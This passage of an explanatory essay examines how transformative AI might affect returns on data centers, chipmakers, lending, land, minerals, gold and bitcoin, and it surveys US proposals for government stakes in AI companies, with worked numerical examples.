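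Companies disagree about how long the equipment lasts. Alphabet, Google's parent, assumes six years for servers and seven to 40 years for data centers. Amazon lengthened its estimate for servers to six years in 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. These accounting estimates affect reported profits. When Alphabet moved from four years to six, its depreciation expense for 2023 fell by $3.9 billion.

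Suppose the computing equipment in the $8.2 billion campus costs $5.6 billion and loses 90% of its value in five years, while the buildings and power connection cost $2.6 billion and lose 20%. To cover that loss, with no return on the investment, the owner has to earn about $1.1 billion a year after paying for electricity, staff and repairs.

A return of 10 percent takes much more. If an asset costs 1, lasts $T$ years and then sells for $v$, the yearly income that gives its owner a return of $r$ is

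$$c = \frac{r\left[1 - v/(1+r)^T\right]}{1-(1+r)^{-T}}$$

Computing equipment that lasts five years would have to earn 25 percent of its purchase price every year, and the whole campus would have to earn about $1.7 billion a year, or 21 percent of its cost. The equipment would have to earn 29 percent a year if it lasted four years and 22 percent if it lasted six.

The formula applies to steady income, but rental prices for old chips may fall. If the equipment's income drops by 30 percent a year, it has to earn 42 percent of its purchase price in the first year to produce the same return. If a late grid connection left the chips idle for that year, the owner would lose all of that income.

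### Power plants, grid connections and supply contracts

A power plant that runs for 40 years and then has no scrap value needs to earn only about 10.2 percent of its cost a year to give its owner a 10 percent return. Earning 2.5 percent a year recovers the original cost over that time. The owner can wait out several bad years, and can sell electricity to factories and homes if AI companies stop buying. But better technology or a surge in plant construction could make electricity cheap long before the 40 years are over.

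A grid connection hardly wears out, and it stays useful through several generations of chips. An owner who leases out a site with power can leave the risk of obsolete chips to the tenant. The connection is valuable because a newcomer may have to wait several years for permits and transmission capacity. Its value would fall if governments sped up approvals or if data centers could generate their own power.

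A long-term contract makes a supplier's income more predictable, but a fixed price turns much of the business into a fixed claim. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Alphabet signed a $9.9 billion agreement in January 2026 to buy power from 2027 to 2047, an average of about $500 million a year. If such a contract fixes the price and electricity later becomes three times as valuable, the buyer gets the benefit. If demand collapses, the supplier still gets paid as long as the buyer is solvent and doesn't force a renegotiation.

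### What the spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter use investment data to estimate how much more productive Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle expect AI to become. The five companies invested $381 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. No company had yet given a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion.

In their model, the amount of equipment that companies want is proportional to its productivity. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace equipment that loses 25 percent of its value a year, they owned $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity is then multiplied by $x$. The companies replace a year's wear, expand their stock to $620x$ billion, and replace the wear on the larger stock for three more years. Total investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so

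$$2452 = 620\left[0.25 + (x-1) + 3(0.25x)\right]$$

which gives $x \approx 2.7$. This is the rise in productivity that would justify the spending if the last dollar of investment earned exactly its required return.

The calculation shows what managers appear to believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the possibility of a bubble, and of a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. The number also depends on the assumptions. It falls to about 2.2 with a depreciation rate of 15 percent, and would be about 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast.

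The four largest companies now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, more than the paper's forecast of $690 billion. With the paper's $65 billion for Oracle, the total is $785 billion to $805 billion, which barely changes the implied jump. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion in 2027, close to the $985 billion that Wachter and Wachter estimated for them.

The 2.7-fold jump applies only to the AI sector, which starts at about 3 percent of the economy. That jump alone would add about 5 percent to total output by 2030. The paper's much larger effects come from assuming a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

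| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Addition to output by 2030 | AI share of output | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 0.42% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 0.55% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 1.00% |

The spending data give the size of the jumps but not their probabilities. Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty. For the years after 2030, they use the S&P 500's low dividend yield to infer a 4 percent yearly chance of a jump. Counting share buybacks would lower that probability.

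The equity premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. Under the paper's main assumption about how cautious investors are, the model's premium without AI is 0.39 percent. The rise of about 3 percentage points reported in the abstract applies only in the limiting case where AI makes up the whole economy. The model's starting level is also far too low, since US shares have beaten Treasury bills by about 6 percentage points a year since 1900. The prediction that AI would raise the premium is therefore more credible than the predicted size of the rise.

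In Wachter and Wachter's model, the typical investor gains from a boom. Shares that pay most in a boom have to offer this investor a higher return, because they pay when the money is least needed. In Chen's model of a singularity, the typical household becomes poorer, so it values AI shares as insurance and accepts a lower return. Chen's assumption fits better for someone who expects to lose their wages to AI.

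Neither model shows that owners of data centers will earn unusual profits. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, companies keep building until the last dollar invested earns only its required return. Even if AI made the economy much more productive, the owner of the campus in the worked example could still earn an ordinary 10 percent.

### What happened to investors in telecoms and Cisco

Telephone and internet companies laid enormous amounts of fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Telecom investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of US output, by Wachter and Wachter's figures, while AI spending was heading for 2.4 percent in 2026. Internet traffic grew many times over in the following years, but more slowly than the builders had promised their lenders. New equipment also let each fiber carry far more data, so capacity grew even faster than the cable network. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing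 and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the benefit went to internet users and the companies that bought the cables cheaply.

Cisco sold the equipment that directed internet traffic. In March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, valued at roughly 200 times its yearly profit. Its shares then lost more than 80 percent of their value. Cisco's revenue tripled over the next 25 years, but the shares didn't regain their closing high until December 2025. Consumer prices had nearly doubled by then, so an investment made at the peak had lost almost half its purchasing power, not counting dividends.

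Nvidia's profits are much larger relative to its market value than Cisco's were. It earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. If it earned that much every quarter and were valued at 200 times its annual profits, it would be worth more than $50 trillion. A fall in profits is a bigger risk to Nvidia's investors than an excessive share price. Its supply commitments could make a downturn worse, because it may have to pay for parts it can no longer sell. In 2001 Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it had built up for orders that never came.

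Railroads are a more hopeful comparison. Wachter and Wachter note that the US network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and that its owners took the next century to abandon about 63 percent of it. Railroads and fiber-optic cables could remain usable until demand caught up. If demand for AI arrives five years late, data center buildings and grid connections will still be useful, but most of today's chips will be nearly worthless.

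### Lending to data centers

Companies increasingly borrow to build. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expect firms to shift from cash flow toward debt to meet their investment needs, with a growing role for private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Much of this debt is not owed by the technology companies themselves. According to Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose*, a separate legal entity usually owns the chips and buildings of a single project and owes its debt.

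Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets worth $30 billion. This debt is the large Meta bond that Halperin mentioned as a sign of AI's effect on interest rates. It pays 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly.

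With $27 billion of debt on a $30 billion asset, a 10 percent fall in the asset's value wipes out the shareholders' stake. If the value fell by a third, to $20 billion, lenders without any other protection would lose $7 billion. Because their claim is fixed, they would not share in the gain if the asset rose in value.

The Hyperion lenders have other protection. Meta has agreed to lease the campus for successive four-year periods from 2029 to 2049. It can leave early, but must make up the difference if the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. The lenders therefore depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay. Many lenders may be relying on the same few companies, since Moody's has counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the largest cloud firms, including $660 billion that isn't on their balance sheets.

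Loans against chips are riskier. Suppose a fund lends 70 percent of the price of new chips and the borrower repays the loan evenly over five years. After two years the borrower still owes 42 percent of the original price. If the chips lose value as in the campus example, they are then worth 64 percent, which is enough to cover the debt. But if several AI labs failed together, many used chips could reach the market at once, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. If that halved their price, the chips would sell for 32 percent of the original price, and the lender would lose about a quarter of what it was owed.

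Data-center debt can also do badly if AI succeeds. If rapid growth raised the interest rate that investors require on such debt from 6.58 to 12 percent, a 20-year bond paying the old rate would lose about 40 percent of its price. In the delayed AI scenario, the danger is instead that borrowers default. Lenders do best if growth is steady, with enough demand to fill the data centers and no large rise in interest rates.

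Shares in data-center landlords also don't offer much diversification. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that their prices used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move roughly one for one with it. They follow non-AI stocks as closely as AI stocks.

### Whether AI would end the shortage of chips

Wang and Chen attribute part of chipmakers' profits to bottleneck rents, which last only as long as the bottleneck does. AI that could design chips would threaten Nvidia first, since design is mostly intellectual work. If competition halved the price of Nvidia's chips while the cost of making them stayed the same, its operating profit at today's sales volume would fall by about three-quarters. Nvidia would need to sell three times as many chips to earn what it does now.

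TSMC could gain from this competition, because more designers with cheaper chips would mean more orders. But each new plant makes chips less scarce, so TSMC's shareholders face the same problem as the owners of Trammell's desert oases. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and says it does not want to leave business to others. Elon Musk plans his own chip plant, Terafab, and TSMC has discussed using some of its capacity.

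New plants still take years. TSMC has just announced another plant in Tainan, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028. AI could find defects and plan construction faster, but someone would still have to make the machines and supply the power. The shortage could therefore last well into a boom, particularly if AI makes each chip more valuable and demand keeps growing faster than supply.

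Once AI and robots could build chip plants and the machines inside them, high margins would be much less likely to last. Competition would push the price of chips toward the cost of the remaining scarce inputs, such as energy, minerals and suitable sites. Hardware owners might still earn large total profits for a while, because the economy would need so much equipment. An investor would have to keep reinvesting to hold on to a share of that equipment.

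In the concentrated AI profits scenario, chipmakers might lose their bargaining power even earlier. A few rich developers could design their own chips, pay for their own plants and make suppliers compete against one another. In the state-controlled scenario, a government could decide who gets chips and at what price. The US already restricts chip sales to China, and Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-center computing chips there in its forecast for the next quarter.

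### A crisis over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, and a blockade or war could stop TSMC's exports. The company is expanding production abroad, and its second Arizona plant is due to begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027. But over the next few years it plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, so Taiwan will remain central to its production.

TSMC's shareholders could lose nearly everything. Companies with no factories in Taiwan would suffer too, since 79 percent of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers. If Nvidia lost 80 percent of its sales for a quarter and its research and overhead costs stayed the same, its operating profit would fall by about 90 percent. ASML would lose orders from a major customer but might sell more machines later if other countries hurried to build plants. Intel, in which the US government has a stake, makes advanced chips in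 the US and could gain customers, but it could not replace TSMC quickly.

If fighting over Taiwan cut off chip supplies, owners of finished data centers elsewhere might benefit, because new competitors couldn't equip theirs and the rent on existing chips would rise. They would gain only if customers could still pay and the fighting did not spread. Lenders to half-built projects could be left with empty buildings.

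Even a small yearly risk of total loss greatly reduces what a share is worth. Suppose investors want a 9 percent return on a company whose dividends grow 5 percent a year. They will pay 25 times next year's dividend. If they come to see a 2 percent yearly chance of losing everything, they will pay only about 17 times, a third less. Someone who buys at the lower price will do well if the crisis never comes, but will still lose everything if it does. Owning TSMC, Nvidia and a cloud firm together would do little to spread this risk, since all three need the same factories.

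## Land, minerals, gold and bitcoin

If AI and robots can cheaply build chip plants, houses and solar panels, the things they can't build will limit output. Economists call these things "land", which includes ore deposits, sunlight, radio frequencies and good locations as well as soil.

Most land that investors can easily buy, such as a house in the suburbs or a patch of desert, is much less likely to hold back AI than certain mineral deposits are. For example, a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz in the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon for chips. If quartz limited the world's supply of AI, those deposits could become enormously valuable, but few investors could buy a stake in them.

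### Economic rent in a copper mine

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used farmland to explain economic rent, the income an owner receives beyond what is needed to keep an asset in use. He applied the same reasoning to mines.

Suppose three copper mines have equal output but ore of different quality. Producing a tonne of copper costs $4,000 at the richest mine, $6,000 at the middle one and $9,000 at the poorest, including a normal return on the equipment. If buyers need all three, the price has to be at least $9,000, or the poorest mine will close. At that price the richest mine earns a rent of $5,000 a tonne, the middle one $3,000 and the poorest nothing. The rent on good ore therefore depends on the cost of mining the worst ore still needed.

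Automation can lower or raise this rent. If robots halve every mine's costs and demand stays the same, the price falls to $4,500 and the richest mine's rent falls to $2,500. But if data centers and robot factories then need so much copper that miners have to open deposits that cost $12,000 a tonne to mine even with robots, the richest mine's rent rises to $10,000. Its owner gains from automation only if demand grows enough to outweigh the lower cost of mining poor ore.

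Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change, and Endogenous Growth*, point out that historical trends contradict the standard theory, which predicts that a mineral's price will rise at the rate of interest. Under that theory, an owner who expects a slower rise would do better to dig up the ore now and invest the money. But better technology has repeatedly turned unwanted rock into usable ore. Recycling and substitutes also limit mineral prices. Robots that sort scrap cheaply would compete with copper mines, and power lines can use aluminum instead of copper.

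### Location, structure and raw resource

The price of a property reflects its location, what people have built on it, and the natural resource itself. Automation affects each of these differently.

| Holding | Location | Structure | Raw resource | What automation could make scarcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban house | About 15% of the price | About 85% | Almost nothing | The location, if people still want it and few can build there |
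| Pasture suited to solar panels | Little, unless a power line is near | Fences and roads | Most of the price | Sunny land, once panels cover much of it |
| Site with a large grid connection | Nearly all, mainly early access to power | Substation and cables | Little | Power that is available now |
| Copper mine | Some, such as distance from a port | Pits and mills | The ore, after the cost of extraction | Rich ore, if demand grows fast enough |

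The figures for the house combine two medians from different sets of houses, so the split between building and land is only approximate. The median US house costs about $411,000, according to Trammell. The median lot under a new for-sale house was worth $60,000 in 2024, according to *Lot Values Trend Higher in 2024* (2025), an analysis by NAHB, the US home builders' association. Most such lots are smaller than a fifth of an acre. A fifth of an acre of Montana pasture costs $184 at Trammell's figure of $920 an acre, so almost all the value of the lot is its location and any roads, pipes and permits that come with it.

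The effect of cheaper construction on a house's price depends on whether builders can add more houses nearby. Suppose robots halve the cost of building. On the edge of a city with plenty of open land, nobody will pay much more for an old house than a new one costs, so the $351,000 structure loses half its value and the price of the whole property falls by about 43 percent.

In a town that allows no more houses, buyers compete for those that exist. They might still pay $411,000. The lot would then be worth about $235,000, and the owner would lose nothing. Lots are most expensive in New England and the Pacific states, where the median price is above $150,000. NAHB's *Median Lot Prices Reach Record Highs in Several U.S. Regions* (2026) notes that both regions are known for restrictive zoning. This scarcity is partly a legal choice, so a legislature could end it.

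Even in the restricted town, the price depends on what buyers earn. If they live on wages and AI takes their jobs, they will offer less. In the delayed AI scenario, they keep their wages and construction stays expensive, so an ordinary house does much better.

Trammell thinks a cheap house is less suited to benefit from automation than almost any other asset, because it isn't used to make or run computers and robots and isn't a luxury that the very rich would compete for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Trammell, made a similar point in a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. Patel said that a house is valuable mainly because its land is close to other people, and that people will no longer be the main factor of production.

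Imas expects people to keep paying for services that involve a human, such as a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person. If such services become a large part of the economy, being near other people could remain valuable even after machines do most other work. This would help land values in city centers more than in distant suburbs.

Pasture could be useful in an automated economy, but it is abundant. A solar farm needs roughly seven acres per megawatt of capacity, which would cost about $6,400 in Montana. If the equipment for each megawatt costs $1 million, land is less than 1 percent of the total. If robots cut the cost of equipment by 90 percent, land would still be only about 6 percent. A rancher who tried to charge far more would lose the deal to a neighbor with equally good pasture. In Ricardo's terms, most of this land is like the poorest mine and earns little or no rent. A field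 beside a transmission line with spare capacity is an exception.

The price of a site with a large grid connection depends on how much sooner it gives the buyer power. Suppose a 200-megawatt data center would earn $300 million a year beyond all its costs, including a 10 percent return on the investment. If a site lets the center open three years earlier, its developer could pay up to about $750 million extra, discounting future profits at 10 percent. On 200 acres, that is about $3.7 million an acre, some 4,000 times the price of Montana pasture. If the wait for power fell from three years to one, the premium would drop to about $270 million. In the delayed AI scenario, the data center would earn no extra profit and the premium would disappear.

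Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses a model to show that a fixed supply of computing capacity doesn't guarantee its owners a lasting rent. If people want only a certain amount of computing and better technology gets more from each machine, the rent falls toward zero. The rent lasts if people want more computing than the capacity can provide. By the same reasoning, more efficient chips would make a grid connection more valuable if demand for AI kept growing, and could make it almost worthless if demand leveled off.

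### The condition for a rising share

Rent can rise while the landowner's share of total output falls. Whether that share grows depends on how easily producers can replace land with other inputs, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below one, producers can't easily replace land, so adding machines makes land much more valuable and raises its share, whereas the share falls if $\sigma$ is above one because producers can replace land fairly easily.

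Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use a standard production function that makes the condition exact. Let $\phi$ be the share of income that goes to owners of land and other natural resources, and let $G$ be the quantity of all other inputs. If the supply of land is fixed, then

$$\frac{\phi_1}{1-\phi_1} = \frac{\phi_0}{1-\phi_0} \times \left(\frac{G_1}{G_0}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}-1}$$

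Suppose land starts with 5 percent of income and other inputs with 95 percent, and automation multiplies the other inputs by ten. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio of land's income to other income rises from 5:95 to 50:95 and land's share rises to 34 percent. If $\sigma$ is 2, the exponent is −0.5, so the ratio falls by a factor of about 3.2 and land's share drops to 1.6 percent.

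| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Land's share, other inputs × 10 | Total land rent, other inputs × 10 | Land's share, other inputs × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | × 48 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | × 11 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 5% | × 8.9 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | × 3.1 | 0.5% |

When other inputs grow tenfold, output grows about seven- to ninefold in every row. With an elasticity of 2, landowners can then buy three times as much as before, but their share of output falls by two-thirds. With an elasticity of 0.9, land's share rises, but slowly: a hundredfold increase in machines takes it from 5 to about 8 percent.

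Rent on land also depends on how much more people buy when automation makes goods cheaper. In Song's model, people buy goods that machines can make and a good in fixed supply, such as land. The rent on the fixed good is a constant fraction of the resources that the automated sector doesn't use. Suppose the economy has 100 units of resources, the automated sector uses 60, and rent equals half of the rest, or 20. Automation then cuts the resources needed to make each machine-made good by 90 percent. If people buy five times as many of these goods, the sector uses only 30 units and rent rises to 35. If they buy 15 times as many, it uses 90 units and rent falls to 5.

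Song therefore rejects the general claim that AI will raise rents on land and resources. Cheaper goods raise rents only if people spend less on those goods in total, which leaves them more to bid for scarce land and resources. The model uses no data, so it can't predict whether total spending on those goods will fall. New products would tend to hold rents down by giving people other things to buy.

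### The dispute over the last bottleneck

*Why real estate is the only investment that matters in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that advanced AI will make energy, labor and construction cheap, while land in the best places stays limited. It therefore recommends owning prime real estate, farmland and land with valuable resources. This argument fits the competitive AI scenario best.

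Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income and that this share shows few signs of rebounding. They rely on Eden and Kuruc, who added up the income from fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture since 1970. The total stayed below 5 percent of world income with no lasting trend, though the population doubled and the stock of machines and buildings grew even faster. If resources had been hard to replace, their share should have risen. Eden and Kuruc conclude that the elasticity of substitution is close to one.

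These figures leave out urban land, and Trammell says the share would be much higher with it. Eden and Kuruc exclude it because people can build more cities, and because its value comes from buildings and people nearby. That makes sense for studying whether nature limits growth, but an investor can learn little about land in Manhattan from the 5 percent figure.

The evidence also comes from a much smaller change than transformative AI would bring. Eden and Kuruc calculate that halving resources per unit of other inputs would raise the resource share from 3 to 30 percent only if the elasticity were about 0.2, which seems very low given the historical record. By the same formula, an elasticity of 0.47 would produce the same rise if other inputs grew tenfold, as would 0.72 if they grew a thousandfold. Eden and Kuruc say they don't want to extrapolate their results far beyond historical experience.

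Eden and Kuruc cite work by Hassler and colleagues showing that the long-run share of resources can also stay flat because firms respond to shortages by inventing ways to use less, even when resources are very hard to replace over short periods. In a fast boom, owners of a scarce mineral might therefore earn very high rents for several years before new technology reduces the need for it. AI could shorten that period by speeding up invention.

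Trammell agrees that all income will presumably go to natural resources eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but thinks their share may stay low for a long time before that. How long depends on how fast growth is. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power on average. If solar farms need seven acres per megawatt of capacity and produce a quarter of that capacity on average, meeting all of this demand would take about 1.5 percent of the world's land. If energy use grew 10 percent a year, panels would cover all the land in about 44 years. At 30 percent a year, they would cover it in about 16.

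The best sites would start to earn high rents well before then. But better panels, nuclear power or solar panels in space would delay the limit, and output could grow faster than energy use. An investor who buys pasture today is therefore betting that growth will be very fast and that panels will remain the cheapest source of energy. Even if both happen, the pasture might do worse for many years than shares in the companies that build on it.

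### Land as a place to keep savings

The history of house prices gives some support to both sides. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) covers house prices in 14 advanced economies since 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed about constant until the middle of the 20th century, despite rapid industrialization. They then rose strongly, and higher land prices explain about 80 percent of the global rise since the Second World War.

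For some 80 years, growth alone didn't make land expensive. Railroads and cars probably helped keep prices down by bringing much more land within reach of cities, and self-driving cars could do so again. The later boom came while wages were rising and many cities restricted construction. Larson, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP codes, and Census Tracts*, find that land prices in large US metropolitan areas rose faster than house prices between 2012 and 2019. The value of the median US lot fell by about 4 percent after inflation in 2025, according to NAHB (2026), and remains below its 2005–2006 peak.

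Land prices can also rise much faster than rents. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2023) explains this with a model in which young people save part of their wages by buying land and sell it when they are old. In this model, the price of land is a fixed fraction of wages. If land is easy to replace in production, its rent grows slowly, but its price keeps up with wages. For example, if wages rise ninefold and rents threefold, the price also rises ninefold, and the price-rent ratio triples.

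Real estate makes up more than half of household wealth in 27 of the 29 rich countries for which Hirano and Toda show data, so demand from savers clearly matters. In their model that demand comes from wages, so if automation halved wages, the price of land would also halve, even if rents were rising. Shareholders could replace workers as buyers, but they would have little reason to if shares in robot factories paid them more. Automation could therefore remove the demand that has made land a good place to keep savings.

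### Gold

Gold and bitcoin pay their owners no income, but they carry no risk of default by a borrower or dilution by a company. To turn them into spending money, an owner has to find a buyer, who usually hopes to resell them later.

An ounce of gold cost $20.67 in 1900 and roughly $4,300 at the end of 2025, about 208 times as much. Its purchasing power rose about 5.5-fold. Relative to US output, its value fell to 11 percent of its 1900 level, a smaller loss than on Treasury bills but a larger one than on long-term bonds. These results depend heavily on the end date, since gold cost only about half as much at the end of 2023. To earn this return, an American owner would also have had to get around the government's 1933 order to hand in gold.

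Gold will hold its value in a boom only if people keep wanting it even though other assets pay well. Suppose safe bills pay 21 percent after inflation while output grows 10 percent, as in the Ramsey rule with $\gamma$ = 2. Anyone who holds gold only for its price gains would want those gains to be at least 21 percent a year after inflation too. At the end of 2025, all the gold ever mined was worth about $30 trillion, or a quarter of the world's yearly output. If its price rose at that rate, this gold would be worth 1.7 times that year's output after 20 years and 11 times after 40. Buyers could not keep paying such prices, and investors who foresaw this would sell early. Jewelers and electronics makers would still need gold, so its price would not fall to zero.

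Gold's outlook is much better if safe interest rates stay low, as they do in Maresca's model. Its price then has to rise only slightly for gold to compete with bills, and gold could keep its share of output if savers kept putting the same fraction of their wealth into it. Gold's prospects, like those of short-term government debt, therefore depend on whether safe rates stay low, which is unsettled. Fear of default, inflation or war could also lead people to accept a lower return on gold.

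The supply of gold has to stay limited as well. Miners add between 1 and 2 percent to the world's stock each year. If robots raised that to 10 percent, an owner's fraction of all gold would halve in about seven years. Robots could do this by making poor ore worth mining, as they could with copper.

Gold is also much easier to steal than land, as Hirano and Toda point out. Every piece of gold is chemically the same, so a thief can melt it down and sell it, while each plot of land is unique and cannot be moved. But an owner who fears the local government can take gold abroad.

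### Bitcoin and its cryptography

Bitcoin's supply is more certain than gold's. Its software allows at most 21 million coins, about 95 percent of which already exist, and a higher price doesn't produce more. But anyone can copy the software and start another currency. Bitcoin's owners therefore face something like displacement, because savers could switch to another coin without anyone diluting bitcoin.

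A bitcoin has no use apart from being held or exchanged, so there is no equivalent of jewelers' demand for gold to limit a fall in its price. Hirano and Toda class cryptocurrencies with paper money as pure bubbles, meaning assets that pay nothing and have value only because people expect to resell them. They note that in theory such an asset can usually have many different prices, including zero. AI agents might use bitcoin to pay one another without a bank, but a digital currency tied to the dollar could do that job with a steadier price.

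Bitcoin also depends on mathematics that AI could undermine. Each owner signs payments with a private key, a secret number. Other computers check the signature against a public key, which is easy to calculate from the private key. Calculating the private key from the public one has to remain impractically slow. If a new algorithm or a large quantum computer made it fast, a thief could work out the private key and spend the coins, and no bank or court could reverse the payment on the network.

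Coins whose public keys are visible would be in more danger than others. These include many early coins and any held at addresses that people have already used to make payments. Other coins reveal only a scrambled form of the public key until their owner spends them. A thief would then have to find the private key in the short time before the network confirms the payment.

Bitcoin's users could switch to a safer kind of signature, but most of them would have to agree on it, and every owner would have to move their coins in time. Nobody can move coins whose keys are lost, so users would have to either leave those coins for thieves to take and sell, or freeze them and break the promise that only the holder of the key controls a coin. The price could collapse as soon as investors believed an attack was possible, even before any theft.

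Miners, the companies and people who add new payments to Bitcoin's record, compete by running the scrambling function trillions of times. A miner that found a weakness in the function that made this much faster could take over the record and reverse its own recent payments, though it could not forge other people's signatures. Bitcoin is therefore a poor hedge against rapid progress in AI, because the systems that transform the economy might also be good enough at mathematics to break it.

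## Government stakes, windfall taxes and nationalization

Owners of shares or mines rely on a state to enforce their claims, and that state can also take part of what they own. Transformative AI would give governments a strong reason to do so, since full automation would remove most of the wages they now tax. In 2025 and 2026, US politicians from both parties looked for ways to give the public part of the AI industry. Their plans ranged from a gift of 5 percent to a levy of 50 percent. An owner's loss depends as much on the method as on the percentage.

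### The US debate, from Intel to OpenAI

In August 2025, the US government took a stake of just under 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. The Biden administration had awarded Intel grants to build factories, and President Trump's Commerce Department demanded shares in return for the money. Wilkins and Tucker wrote in July 2026 that the stake was worth five times what the government had paid (*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*).

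The US government bought 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, in July 2025. On May 21, 2026, it announced stakes in nine quantum-computing companies. That brought the total to 26 companies and $23.9 billion, according to *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* by the investment blogger Moe On Margin (2026).

AI developers were the next companies considered for government stakes. At the beginning of June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sanders introduced a bill on June 18.

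Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks on a smaller deal. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 percent too. At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, its 5 percent would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American.

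Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had judged Sanders's bill to tax AI companies unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill expires with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

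With an eye on the 2028 election, some progressives are therefore already considering how a future administration could use the government's stakes for their goals, according to Mueller (2026), *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*. Trump's plan depends less on Congress, but the White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

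### Six ways to take part of a company

| Method | What owners lose | What US law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Donated shares | Nothing if someone else gives their own shares, or a small dilution if the company issues new ones | The company's consent, and a law that lets an agency keep the shares |
| New shares issued to the state | A fixed fraction of every future profit | The company's consent or an act of Congress |
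| Windfall tax | Part of profits above a threshold | An act of Congress |
| Regulation that caps profit | All profit above the cap | An act of Congress that leaves owners a fair return |
| Purchase with compensation | Future gains, in return for today's value | Authority and money from Congress |
| Seizure without compensation | Everything the state takes | A constitutional amendment, or courts that no longer enforce the Constitution |

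Under the Intel contract, the company issued shares to the government in exchange for money. The government could make similar deals with AI developers that want grants, loans or contracts. Donated shares would be harder for the government to keep, because the Treasury's general authority to accept them requires it to sell them and use the money to reduce the public debt.

Trump's officials have discussed putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or into "Trump Accounts", the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Either plan would probably need legislation. The law now restricts the accounts to broad index funds, and an executive order cannot create a wealth fund, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically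 important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a tax that companies pay in new shares. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, AI data centers, the chips and equipment inside them, or advanced robots, so Nvidia and many data-center owners would have to pay along with AI developers. Companies with other businesses, such as Alphabet, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, and the government would take half of the AI part only.

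### What an owner keeps

If a company issues enough new shares to give the state 5 percent of the total, each existing owner's fraction falls to 95 percent of what it was. The company's value has to rise by only 5.3 percent to make up for this, and the owners could come out ahead if the gift persuades the government to regulate the company less strictly. This is the main complaint about voluntary stakes from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who designed the tax behind Sanders's bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they call such deals a form of corruption, in which companies bribe Trump to hold off regulation.

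Giving the state a 50 percent stake would halve each existing owner's fraction of the company. Anthropic has 13.37 billion shares outstanding and would have to issue the same number to the state. Under the bill, the company would also have to give the state one new share for every share it later issued to anyone else, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. If Anthropic then issued the roughly 4.9 billion shares it has promised to employees, Amazon and others, today's owners would keep 37 percent of their original fraction, compared with 73 percent without the tax.

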